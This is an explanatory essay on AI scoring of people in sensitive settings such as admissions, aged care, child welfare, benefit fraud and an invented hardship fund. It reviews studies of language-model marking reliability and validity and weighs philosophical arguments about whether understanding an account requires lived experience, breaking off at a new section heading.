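# Human review of AI scoring in sensitive settings, and the limits of machine moral intuition

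## How AI scores people, and where a human reviewer comes in

In AI scoring of people, software assigns a number or category, called the *score*, to a person or to their account of their life, and the score informs a decision about them. In a *sensitive setting*, the score affects something serious and the evidence includes intimate or painful facts about a person's life. Organisations that score people in such settings often have a human reviewer work alongside the system. They expect the reviewer to contribute an understanding of what the applicant has lived through, empathy, and a moral sense, all of which critics say the software lacks.

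AI scoring of people is already common. University admissions offices across the United States are turning to AI to help read essays and review transcripts, according to Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). Australia sorts older people into funding levels for care using what *Aged care single assessment system*, a notice from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), calls a "rules-based algorithm". In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect have used a risk score since August 2016 when deciding whether to open an investigation, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. People who request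 an advance need help with bills or other costs before their first payment arrives, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In mental health, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to infer personality, emotional state and symptoms from conversations, diaries and social media posts.

### From an account to a number

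Scoring usually starts from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. An essay rubric might cover argument, evidence and language. One for emergency grants might cover how severe and how urgent the need is. A human scorer reads the essay or application, compares it with the rubric and writes down a number. Software can produce a number in several ways, and the important difference is where the standard comes from.

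In a fixed-rule system, people write the standard down in advance. An assessor records the person's situation as answers on a form, such as whether they can wash unaided and how many times they fell last year. The rules assign points to each answer, and the total determines the category. Nothing left off the form affects the result, so the same answers always lead to the same category, and anyone with the rules could work it out by hand.

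A statistical model takes its standard from past cases. Developers gather records whose outcome they know, and the software finds the weights that best predict that outcome from the recorded facts. The Allegheny tool uses hundreds of data elements in this way, Allegheny County (2019) reports. The DWP's model learned from data about earlier fraudulent claims, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. Essay scoring began along the same lines. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace it to Project Essay Grade, a system of 1966 that used linear regression on surface features. Its formula had roughly this shape:

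predicted mark = a + b₁ × (word count) + b₂ × (sentence length) + b₃ × (punctuation) + …

Regression finds the values of a and the b's that bring the predictions as close as possible to human raters' marks. The formula has no term for what the essay is about.

A *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read the account itself and return a score or a written assessment. The operator may just write a prompt, a set of instructions that often includes the rubric, and ask for a number. In that case, the model relies on its general training. Developers can also train it further on local examples. Fortune (2025) reported that Virginia Tech's AI essay reader learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

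*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested plain prompting on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked for the students' degrees. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked them again. The study compared 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, varying how much of the rubric the prompt contained, what it told the model about the usual spread of grades, and whether the model was to give a mark directly, go criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class first. The full rubric made none of the models more accurate. Two performed about the same with it, and Gemini's average error rose by more than a mark. Including a rubric in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the marks follow the rubric.

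People decide what a score leads to, usually by setting a cut-off. The DWP's staff review claims whose risk score is above a threshold. In Allegheny County, a score of 1 to 12 where all the children are aged seven or older triggers a "low-risk protocol", which sets the default to no investigation, while a high-risk protocol sets it to investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do so, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's human services department. Where to put a cut-off is a policy choice about which mistakes to tolerate. With a higher threshold, a fund will turn away more people in real need, but with a lower one it will run out of money sooner.

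### An invented example: the hardship fund

In this invented case, a hardship fund gives one-off grants to people in crisis. Applicants write a statement, a language model scores it from 1 to 12 against the fund's rubric, and the fund pays those who score 7 or higher. One applicant describes leaving a violent home. The statement is flat and unemotional, recounting the events in order without mentioning fear. The model gives it a 5, which is below the fund's threshold.

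That 5 might be correct. The applicant may have savings or somewhere safe to stay, and the rubric may rightly put other people first. But the system might have scored how distressed the applicant sounds, when the fund wanted to know how much help they need. A reviewer can't tell which happened from the score alone.

### Would the statement get a 5 again, and would the 5 mean anything?

Testing specialists distinguish a score's reliability from its validity. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) defines *reliability* as precision, meaning that repeating the test gives the same result. *Validity*, the harder question, is whether the result is meaningful and the assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. The paper illustrates the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would all agree on a student's score, but the score would cover only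 a small part of how well the student writes.

Language models now do well on the narrowest kind of reliability, giving the same work nearly the same mark each time. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark the same 165 assignments five times under identical settings. The intraclass correlation between repeat marks, where 1 means perfect consistency, ranged from 0.968 to 0.999. The degree class stayed the same for 99.4% of assignments with the most consistent model and 86.7% with the least consistent. Even the lower figure is good, but it means that about one assignment in eight changed class at least once, which would matter to a student near a cut-off.

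This consistency also depends on keeping the prompt unchanged. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100, whereas GPT's barely changed. If the hardship fund rewords its instructions in March, an application scored in April may get a different mark than it would have in February.

A model can score consistently but agree much less with people. In a validation exercise for a writing-feedback tool, *iRULER* (2026) reports five runs of one OpenAI model over 640 short essays by learners of English. On language use, the runs agreed with one another at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and with expert raters at 0.66. Corsi and colleagues found a wider gap when they compared how models and staff ranked the assignments. The best single model, which was not the same at all three universities, reached a correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham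 and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan.

Those figures fall within a wide range. Li and colleagues synthesised 65 essay-scoring studies, looking mainly at quadratic weighted kappa, and found values from 0.00 to 0.97. On this statistic, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each disagreement is penalised by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Agreement depends so much on the task, the model and the prompt that there is little support for a general claim that language models do, or do not, score like people. Most of the studies, 55 of the 65, dealt with language-learning tasks. A statement about leaving a violent home is a different kind of text, so agreement on student essays is only indirect evidence of how well a model would score it.

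All three models in the UK marking study gave marks that were compressed towards the low 60s. On average, they marked work 11.6 marks higher than staff did when staff had given it less than 50, and 11.9 marks lower when staff had given it a first. When staff marked two assignments ten marks apart, the models marked them about three apart. If the hardship fund's system did the same, its scores would bunch around the middle of the 12-point scale, next to the cut-off at 7, and small errors would decide many cases.

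A second model would be a poor check on this. The three models in that study all erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, against 18.8% if their errors had been independent. However, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found low agreement on short psychology essays in Italian, both between models and between models and people. The two studies used different languages, essays and models, any of which may explain the conflict. An organisation that wants to rely on several models would have to test on its own material whether their errors are independent.

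Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each text to see which ones correlated with the marks. Nearly all were linguistic, such as vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five features, and the models' combined mark with twenty. Some of that difference arises because averaging the models' marks removes noise, which strengthens the remaining correlations. At Nottingham, the difference largely disappeared. The study did not set out to measure emotional tone. Still, the finding gives the fund a reason to check whether its score of 5 reflects the writing.

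### Why a model inherits its raters' standard

Nearly all these tests compare AI scores with human scores, which are also inconsistent. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier work on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the compulsory unit. When a model and a marker disagree, the disagreement is counted as the model's error, even when the marker was careless or wrong.

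When a model is trained on human ratings, those ratings define the right answer, because training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its output and the raters' scores. Suppose the hardship fund trained its system on ten years of caseworkers' scores, and the caseworkers had tended to give an 8 to a tearful account and a 5 to a flat account of the same events. The model that copied them best would also give the flat account a 5, and a validation report would record excellent agreement. Pooling scores from many raters averages out individual quirks, such as one caseworker's harsher scoring on Mondays, but leaves in place any tendency that most of them share.

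Prompting a model without local examples avoids copying the fund's own caseworkers, but human scores tend to influence the results again when developers choose between prompts. For each model, Corsi and colleagues picked the prompt whose scores came closest to those of staff. This is sensible, but it rewards agreement with staff whatever their scores were based on. Hand-written rules also depend on human judgment. Australia's aged-care tool, as Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out, relies on experts' estimates of the support people would need, which experts can disagree about.

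Statistical risk scores have the same problem because of the outcome they predict. In 2019, Allegheny County said its tool predicted whether a child would later enter foster care. The county's current page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm within two years. Screeners want to know about harm, but a foster placement is an official decision, and agencies can miss harm or remove a child who would have been safe at home. A model that predicts placements accurately could therefore repeat the agencies' errors.

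The DWP's fraud model shows that a score can be informative and still burden some groups more than others. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) reports that the department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample. The department's analysis also showed that the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. Those groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claim.

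### Where the reviewer comes in

People shape a scoring system before anyone reviews its output. They write the rubric, supply the ratings or choose the outcome to predict, and set the cut-off. A reviewer then looks at a particular case. When a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect, the system is said to have a *human in the loop*.

A reviewer's powers depend on where the organisation puts them in the process. An Allegheny supervisor can override a default, but Australian aged-care assessors cannot replace the automated result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*. If reviewers see only the cases on one side of a cut-off, they cannot catch mistakes on the other. For example, a hardship fund that checked only its payments would not recheck the applicant who scored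 5.

Suppose a caseworker at this fund checks each refusal before the letter goes out, and opens the file to find the applicant's statement with the score of 5 beside it. Can the system that produced the score understand the statement, in whatever sense the decision requires? What would the caseworker add by reading it? And what does the applicant gain from that reading, when the caseworker has already seen the score and has many other files to get through?

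## What lived experience is, and whether understanding it requires having it

The caseworker at the hardship fund has probably been frightened, tired and short of money at some point. Most people assume the software never has, and many conclude that it therefore can't understand a statement about leaving a violent home. Whether they are right depends on what it takes to understand someone's experience. Philosophers worked on that question long before anyone used computers to score applications.

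*Lived experience* is what a person knows about a situation, such as illness, poverty or displacement, from having been through it. The phrase translates *Erlebnis*, to which the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) gave a special meaning, according to Phenomenology Online's *Dilthey, Wilhelm*. The verb *erleben* can mean living through something meaningful, and Dilthey used the noun for the experience itself, in which thinking, feeling and willing go together. Today the phrase tends to mean the knowledge gained from the experience, which is why a charity can advertise for staff "with lived experience" of homelessness.

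### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding an experience" can mean at least three things. One is *knowing what it is like*, such as how the fear felt on the night an applicant left their partner. Another is *grasping what it meant in that person's life*. One applicant may have lost their congregation and a mother who took the partner's side, while for another, leaving ended the worst ten years of their life. A third is *predicting what follows from it*, such as whether the applicant will miss work, go back, or run out of money within days.

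Dilthey's work bears most on meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) quotes a passage in which Dilthey, tired from overwork, looks through his files and worries about the unfinished manuscripts in them. To describe that worry fully, he has to recall other experiences connected with it. Someone who had felt exactly the same tiredness but knew nothing about the manuscripts would miss most of the worry.

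Prediction doesn't require knowing what an experience is like, at least in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry quotes a 1958 thought experiment by the philosopher Herbert Feigl about a Martian who has a complete science of human behaviour but no compassion or piety. At an Armistice commemoration, the Martian could predict everything the people present would do and say without being acquainted with any of the feelings involved. A perfect risk score would be much like the Martian's predictions, accurate but made without any acquaintance with what people feel.

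### The argument that a machine cannot judge the account

The argument against machine judges concerns the first kind of understanding, knowing what an experience is like:

1. Judging an account of an experience requires knowing what the experience is like.
2. Only someone who has had the experience, or something like it, knows what it is like.
3. AI systems have had no such experience.
4. So AI systems cannot judge the account.

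The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Philosophers have argued most about premise 2.

### Premise 2: whether a person has to have had the experience

Premise 2 has a strict form and a loose one. In the strict form, a person knows what it is like to do something only if they have done it themselves. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath, 2024) calls this the "experience condition" and finds it in pop songs as well as in philosophy, quoting Smokey Robinson. The loose form adds "or something like it", so what it requires depends heavily on how similar the other experience must be.

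The best-known discussion is Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats presumably are conscious, but most of them perceive the world mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic, but that only shows what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. People draw on their own experience when they imagine, and Nagel thinks that adding to or subtracting from that experience cannot produce the bat's.

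For Nagel, a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, and one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. The more they differ, the less success they can expect. So the bat example supports premise 2 only in its loose form.

Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment removes the difference in species. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary, while in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. For the hardship fund, only a more modest point matters, that no amount of description was enough for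 Mary. A language model trained on an enormous amount of writing about fear might be in her position.

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that Mary gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, but does not learn a new fact. On this view, Mary in her room is a little like someone who has read every book about swimming but cannot swim. Lewis thought that, outside far-fetched cases involving magic or future neuroscience, people get these abilities by having the experience.

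Critics reply that a person can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who has never seen cherry red but can visualise any shade between two that she knows. Once told that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she can imagine it, but Conee argues that she doesn't know what seeing it is like until she actually imagines it. Conversely, someone who cannot imagine colours would surely know what green is like while staring at something green. These cases count against Lewis's claim that the knowledge simply is the abilities, but less against the idea that the two usually go together.

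If Lewis is even roughly right, it makes sense to ask which abilities a scorer needs. Recognising fear when one feels it is a different ability from finding fear in a stranger's flat prose. Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the Mary case illustrates the difference. Marianna also grows up without colour, then sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but not the sky or any picture of it. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but still can't tell which of her new colour experiences other people have when they look up on a clear day. Similarly, a reviewer who knows fear well may be unable to tell from a page whether this applicant felt it.

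L. A. Paul extended the idea from seeing colours to experiences that change a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry explains that an experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences and goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and the entry adds war, bereavement and changes of social position. Other people's reports are of limited help. Hearing that durian fruit "smells like dead rats", an example of Paul's from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, will not tell anyone what tasting it is like. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) adds that many such experiences unfold gradually, over long periods. That fits much of what a hardship fund reads about,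 such as years of debt or of living with a violent partner.

Several philosophers think Paul overstates the barrier. Elizabeth Harman argues that a person can learn something of parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling, and Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting or raising a cat. Paul replied to Harman that someone with close enough experience might know what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent would not be transformative for them. This reply keeps the principle but makes it relative to the person, so nobody can tell from the event alone who is unable to understand it.

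In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) asks what counts as a new type of experience. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives, but for someone who has climbed Kilimanjaro and used ice axes, crampons and oxygen masks, the only new type of experience Everest would add is "climbing Everest". If types are that narrow, eating each strawberry is a new type of experience too. Kind thinks that people can often work out what an unfamiliar experience is like by adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had, a process she calls *imaginative scaffolding*.

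Cath grades knowledge of what an experience is like, using the example of going to war. A veteran has gold knowledge. An ambulance officer who has seen terrible injuries and people in shock, and who then reads soldiers' accounts, can have silver knowledge, which draws on similar experiences. Someone with no similar experience can still get bronze knowledge from testimony, novels and research. Bronze knowledge can be extensive. Cath says that Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans, knows more about what war is like than he does, though neither of them has been to war.

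Some simple experiences, such as seeing red, may have no parts from which someone could imagine them. Cath thinks the strict form of premise 2 may well be true of these experiences in normal circumstances. Leaving a violent home is a complex experience. It may involve fear, shame, packing in a hurry and not knowing where one will sleep, and many readers have experienced some of these in other situations. Mary's room is therefore a poor guide to it, and the strict form of premise 2 is false for most of what applicants write about. The loose form is plausible for gold and silver knowledge. Anyone who can learn from other people's reports can have bronze knowledge, and that would include a language model if such a system can know anything at all.

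### Premise 1: what the rubric asks the scorer to know

Premise 1 is easiest to test against an actual list of criteria. Suppose the hardship fund's rubric has five items:

| Rubric item | What the scorer mainly needs |
| --- | --- |
| Savings and income | Facts, such as a bank balance |
| A safe place to sleep | Facts, and a prediction about whether it will stay safe |
| What happens without a grant in the next two weeks | Prediction |
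| What the grant would make possible for this applicant | A grasp of what matters in this person's life |
| How much the applicant has suffered | Some knowledge of what the events were like |

Knowing what it is like to flee doesn't help a scorer with the first item, and helps little with the second and third. The scorer needs to find out whether the friend with the sofa lives two streets from the violent partner. But prediction also has a weakness, which a point by the philosopher Sarah Moss helps to show. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one cannot rely on the figure of a half, and neither can a woman who hasn't ruled it out. Similarly, a system that has learned what usually happens after people leave violent homes may be wrong about an applicant who differs from the others in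 some way that the file omits. A caseworker who relies on past cases can make the same mistake.

The fourth item requires understanding what the money means to the applicant. Perhaps they want it for a train fare to see a sister they haven't seen in six years, the only relative who believed them. Even a reader who had once fled would have to learn that from the rest of the file or by asking.

Premise 1 is most plausible for the fifth item, but even there it is too strong. Doctors who have never had kidney stones judge them to be very painful because many patients have told them so. Bronze knowledge may be enough to rank one kind of suffering above another, though silver knowledge could help with small details. If the statement mentions that the children's shoes had stood by the door for weeks, a reader who has lived in fear may see at once why they were there, while another reader would have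 to learn it from someone else's account.

Dilthey distinguished claims about states of affairs, which are true or false, from expressions of lived experience, which he thought people should judge as truthful or untruthful. The applicant's flat statement contains plenty of claims like "I have £40" but hardly any expressions like "I stopped being myself in that house". Any scorer therefore has little evidence about suffering, so a low mark on that item would reveal very little about how much the applicant suffered.

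So premise 1 is false for most of this rubric. A fund could make it closer to true by giving most of the marks for suffering, but then payments would depend mostly on how bad things felt, and the fund set out to pay people for what they needed.

### Premise 3: whether a machine could have experiences

Nobody has settled whether a machine could have experiences. Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia?*, argues that it could not. A living body has to keep itself within narrow limits or die, and an animal senses how well its body is doing this through feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain. Fuchs argues that consciousness grows out of this regulation of the whole organism. A robot has no metabolism and does not produce its own parts, and in his view it has nothing to feel because it has no concern for its own survival.

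Fuchs contrasts this with the view of Daniel Dennett, who held that comprehension is an effect of "competences piled on competences" and that the power lies in the whole system, whatever hardware it runs on. Fuchs objects that Dennett merely defines comprehension as good performance, and so never shows how experience would arise. But Fuchs's own argument depends on the claim that only living things can feel, which someone who agrees with Dennett has no reason to accept. The paper also lists questions that computers could not handle, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, which language models now answer easily. Fuchs had allowed that this might happen, and his argument does not depend on computers failing such questions.

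Performance alone is unlikely to settle whether a model has lived experience. Nagel pointed out that a robot could be described in terms of its functions and behave like a person even if it experienced nothing. A model's fluent writing about fear is therefore weak evidence that it has ever been afraid.

Evidence that language models are conscious would also weaken premise 3 less than one might expect. A conscious model would still never have gone hungry or lain awake listening for a key in the lock. Its experiences might be as remote from the applicant's as the bat's are from ours. Someone defending machine scoring would do better to dispute premise 1.

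### What the argument implies about human reviewers

If the strict version of the argument were sound, it would exclude most human reviewers too. A caseworker may read about an eviction, a stillbirth, a deportation and a violent marriage in one afternoon, and few people have been through all four. Nagel noted that the problem also exists between people. He thought, for example, that he could not access the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. Paul, whom Cath quotes, wrote that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country "cannot know what it is like to be an impoverished woman living in Ethiopia".

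Recruiting reviewers who have been through the same event would help less than it seems. In Cath's example, Marama has good nerves and knows from experience what caving is like for her, but she may be quite wrong about what it is like for Bill, who has claustrophobia. Memories also fade. Someone who last ate Vegemite years ago may imagine the taste only vaguely, and a reviewer who left a violent home thirty years ago may have similar difficulty imagining what living there was like.

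A defender of human review can reply that people don't need the same history to understand each other, because they share so much else. Fuchs lists being born and growing up, needing air, food and warmth, waking and sleeping, and having to die. He argues that people interpret everything others say to them against the background of this common form of life. For example, a caseworker who has never been homeless has still been cold. This reply uses the loose form of premise 2 and counts ordinary human life as "something like" the applicant's experience. Most caseworkers are then qualified to judge the account and, if Fuchs is right about machines, the software is not.

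Dilthey's account of understanding supports part of this reply. People grow up among shared meanings, so a child knows what a room with arranged chairs is for. This background is enough for what he called *elementary understanding*. When something puzzles a reader, they need *higher understanding*, in which they look for a wider context that would make sense of it. At its fullest, higher understanding lets the reader follow events forward and re-experience them, as one can with the verses of a poem.

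In his later work, however, Dilthey held that a reader has to start from outward expressions, such as words and deeds, and he left psychological claims about an author until last. He did not think that people understand each other by looking inward and assuming that others are the same. On this view, a caseworker reading the flat statement would check the rest of the file before imagining how they would have felt. The applicant might have written the statement with a police officer, or have already told the story to four agencies.

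That shortcut can do harm. Cath reports Helen Ngo's argument that a white person who tries a simulation of everyday racism may conclude that such incidents are not so bad, because they don't feel the same to that person as they do to people who live with racism. In 2017, an Australian charity drew criticism for giving chief executives virtual-reality headsets that simulated homelessness. The executives knew that the experience would soon be over and that they could leave at any time. Nomy Arpaly describes a depressed person whose family disbelieve what they hear about the depression because they trust their own poor imagination of it more.

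Shared humanity therefore gives a reviewer a starting point that software may lack, and it is most useful for rubric items about how an experience felt. It can also mislead the reviewer, because silver knowledge can be worse than bronze when the reviewer uses it to overrule what the applicant has written. Cath advises humility and deference to people who have had the experience.

### Who is believed, and whose experience lacks accepted words

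Deference depends on believing people, and hearers don't believe everyone equally. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), used the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a Black defendant. A caseworker who doubts the applicant's flat statement because "real" victims of violence are supposed to sound terrified may be committing testimonial injustice. Sharing a body and a fear of death with the applicant doesn't prevent this. Using software doesn't prevent it either if the software learned its standard from caseworkers who doubted applicants for the same reason.

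Fricker's other category, *hermeneutical injustice*, concerns experiences for which a society lacks adequate shared concepts. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, women who suffered it had trouble explaining, even to themselves, what was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience gives Elizabeth Barnes's example of disabled people, who can readily see themselves as a "brave inspiration" but less readily as a "thriving person in an unconventional body."

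At the hardship fund, the problem could begin with the form, which might ask about injuries and threats but not about a partner who took the applicant's wages and checked their phone. The applicant may write only that the partner "handled the money", and a reader who relies on the form's categories will overlook it. A language model might overlook it too, since it learns from what people have already written. Or it might do better than the caseworker because it has learned from many survivors' accounts that the caseworker has never read.

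*Standpoint theory*, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1980s, offers a different reason to value lived experience. It holds that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can come to see features of it that those at the top overlook. Most versions say that this insight takes work, usually with others in the same position, and doesn't come automatically from having suffered. Critics answer that members of a disadvantaged group differ from one another, so no one member can speak for all. Cath makes the compatible point that two LGBTQIA+ students who differ in class, race and temperament can still recognise a good deal in each other's stories.

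For a scoring system, this is a reason to involve people with lived experience before any statement arrives. Someone who once depended on a fund like this one may know which question is missing from the form. Adding that question would help every later applicant in the same situation, including those whose files no caseworker opens.

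## What language models can infer from a person's account

A reader can get much of the information the hardship fund's rubric requires from a text alone. Researchers have tested how much of it language models recover by comparing the models' readings with those of trained experts, ordinary readers and the people who wrote the accounts. The results depend heavily on which group the models are compared with.

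### Reading conversations about personal trouble

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which someone describes a problem and a helper replies. In a quarter of them, software played the person with the problem. Three communications experts, all co-authors, rated the helpers' replies on 21 questions from four frameworks for judging empathic communication. Paid online crowdworkers answered the same questions, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

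The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic common in essay scoring. Across the questions, the median agreement between experts was 0.58. For Gemini, which the paper analyses in most detail, median agreement with the experts' middle rating was 0.60, and for the crowdworkers it was 0.33. The comparison with the experts slightly favours Gemini, because the middle of three expert ratings is less noisy than a single expert's rating, and because Gemini's prompt included three examples with expert scores. Even so, Gemini's ratings were much closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were.

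The experts agreed most on things that were explicit in the words. On whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.73, and Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.86. On whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings, the experts' agreement was lower, from 0.26 to 0.62, which leaves a model without a clear standard to meet.

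Gemini did worst at judging whether the helper had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.17, while agreement between experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. In one conversation, the helper writes, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings. A hardship file might contain a similar remark from a landlord or a police officer, which could explain why the applicant stopped asking for help.

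All these ratings concern the helper's reply, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model reads the person in trouble. The standard for judging the model is also how experts rated the reply, which can differ from how that person felt about it. In one of the four sets of conversations, the people with the problem had rated how the reply made them feel. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, crowdworkers matched those ratings better (0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that this is because crowdworkers and the people with the problem both rated generously. Still, a model can match experts closely without matching the person who had the problem.

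In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), writers labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", and then human annotators and language models labelled the same posts. Neither group matched the writers' labels well, with agreement ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion and the annotator, though the models beat the human annotators on most emotions. The models also generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so, as in essay marking, a second model would be a poor check on the first. The caseworker's own impression may be no better, since the human annotators also did poorly.

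### Tests with an answer key

Language models do very well on psychologists' standard tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

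The full items of three of the tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. That probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because the models scored 86% on a test of regulating one's own emotions, compared with 56% for people, and that test's items are copyrighted and harder to find.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested eleven models, some of them very small. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect marks on Strange Stories, which tests whether a reader spots misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and attempts at persuasion. The paper describes this as outperforming humans, but the best-scoring human group was eight-year-olds in the UK. On the Alfonso test, GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 73% and Gemini 71%, while psychology students in Sydney averaged 71%. For the same test, Schlegel and colleagues used a human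 average of 60%, taken from another group of Australian undergraduates. Much of the models' lead therefore depends on which people they are compared with.

These tests measure *cognitive empathy*, which is working out what another person thinks and feels. Williams and Rosman also gave the models a questionnaire on *affective empathy*, which is feeling some of what another person feels. The same three models scored 12 to 14, while psychology students averaged over 44. Since the questionnaire asks test-takers to describe themselves, the low scores may mainly reflect how companies train their models to talk about themselves. They are weak evidence of how well a model reads a text.

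A high score on a fixed-answer test shows that a model can choose the answer the test's designers intended. In the Alfonso test, the correct answers come from a theory about which situations produce which emotions, so the items test knowledge of what people usually feel. If Alfonso needed that supervisor's reference for a visa, he might feel regret, but that answer would presumably be scored as wrong.

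The emotion-regulation test has a similar difficulty. One item describes a boss who complains after the test-taker finishes a demanding project, and one possible response is to think the boss is always unfair. The test counts blaming others as a "maladaptive" strategy, but some bosses are always unfair. A reader who applied that standard to hardship statements might conclude that an applicant who blames a violent partner is coping badly.

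Fixed-answer tests also require little searching from the test-taker, because their stories run from a couple of sentences to about 140 words and nearly every detail bears on the answer. A hardship file contains many irrelevant details and may omit the most important fact. The survey of psychological measurement by Li and colleagues reports that many openly available models fail tests of this general kind after trivial changes to the task. It also describes a study closer to real use, in which GPT-4 interviewed people in open conversation and estimated their personalities. The estimates correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.443 at best, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between people.

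### Scoring personal qualities in admissions essays

In an early test of AI scoring, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) obtained 309,594 college applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or a job. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed, including leadership, perseverance and *prosocial purpose*, a wish to help others. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to predict those marks.

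RoBERTa's scores correlated with the research assistants' marks at 0.74 on average, and with the admissions officers' at 0.62. Agreement among the officers was only 0.28, lower than their agreement with the model. The model's accuracy was similar across demographic groups. Roughly one in ten correlations differed by group, and about half of those differences favoured the disadvantaged group.

The scores predicted who would graduate within six years only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. For the essays that people had also read, the human marks predicted graduation no better. Graduation is hard for any reader to predict from a short essay about softball, because it depends on money, health and much else that the essay won't mention.

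The model relied on words such as "president", "leader" and "captain" when it scored leadership. It also scored the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" extremely high for prosocial purpose. Lira and colleagues comment that algorithms look for patterns and so are "blind to exceptions". A current model would probably not make the heroin mistake, but it is less certain to recognize a less obvious exception, such as a teenager who ran the household while a parent was ill and described it as "helping out at home".

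### Whose writing a model treats as normal

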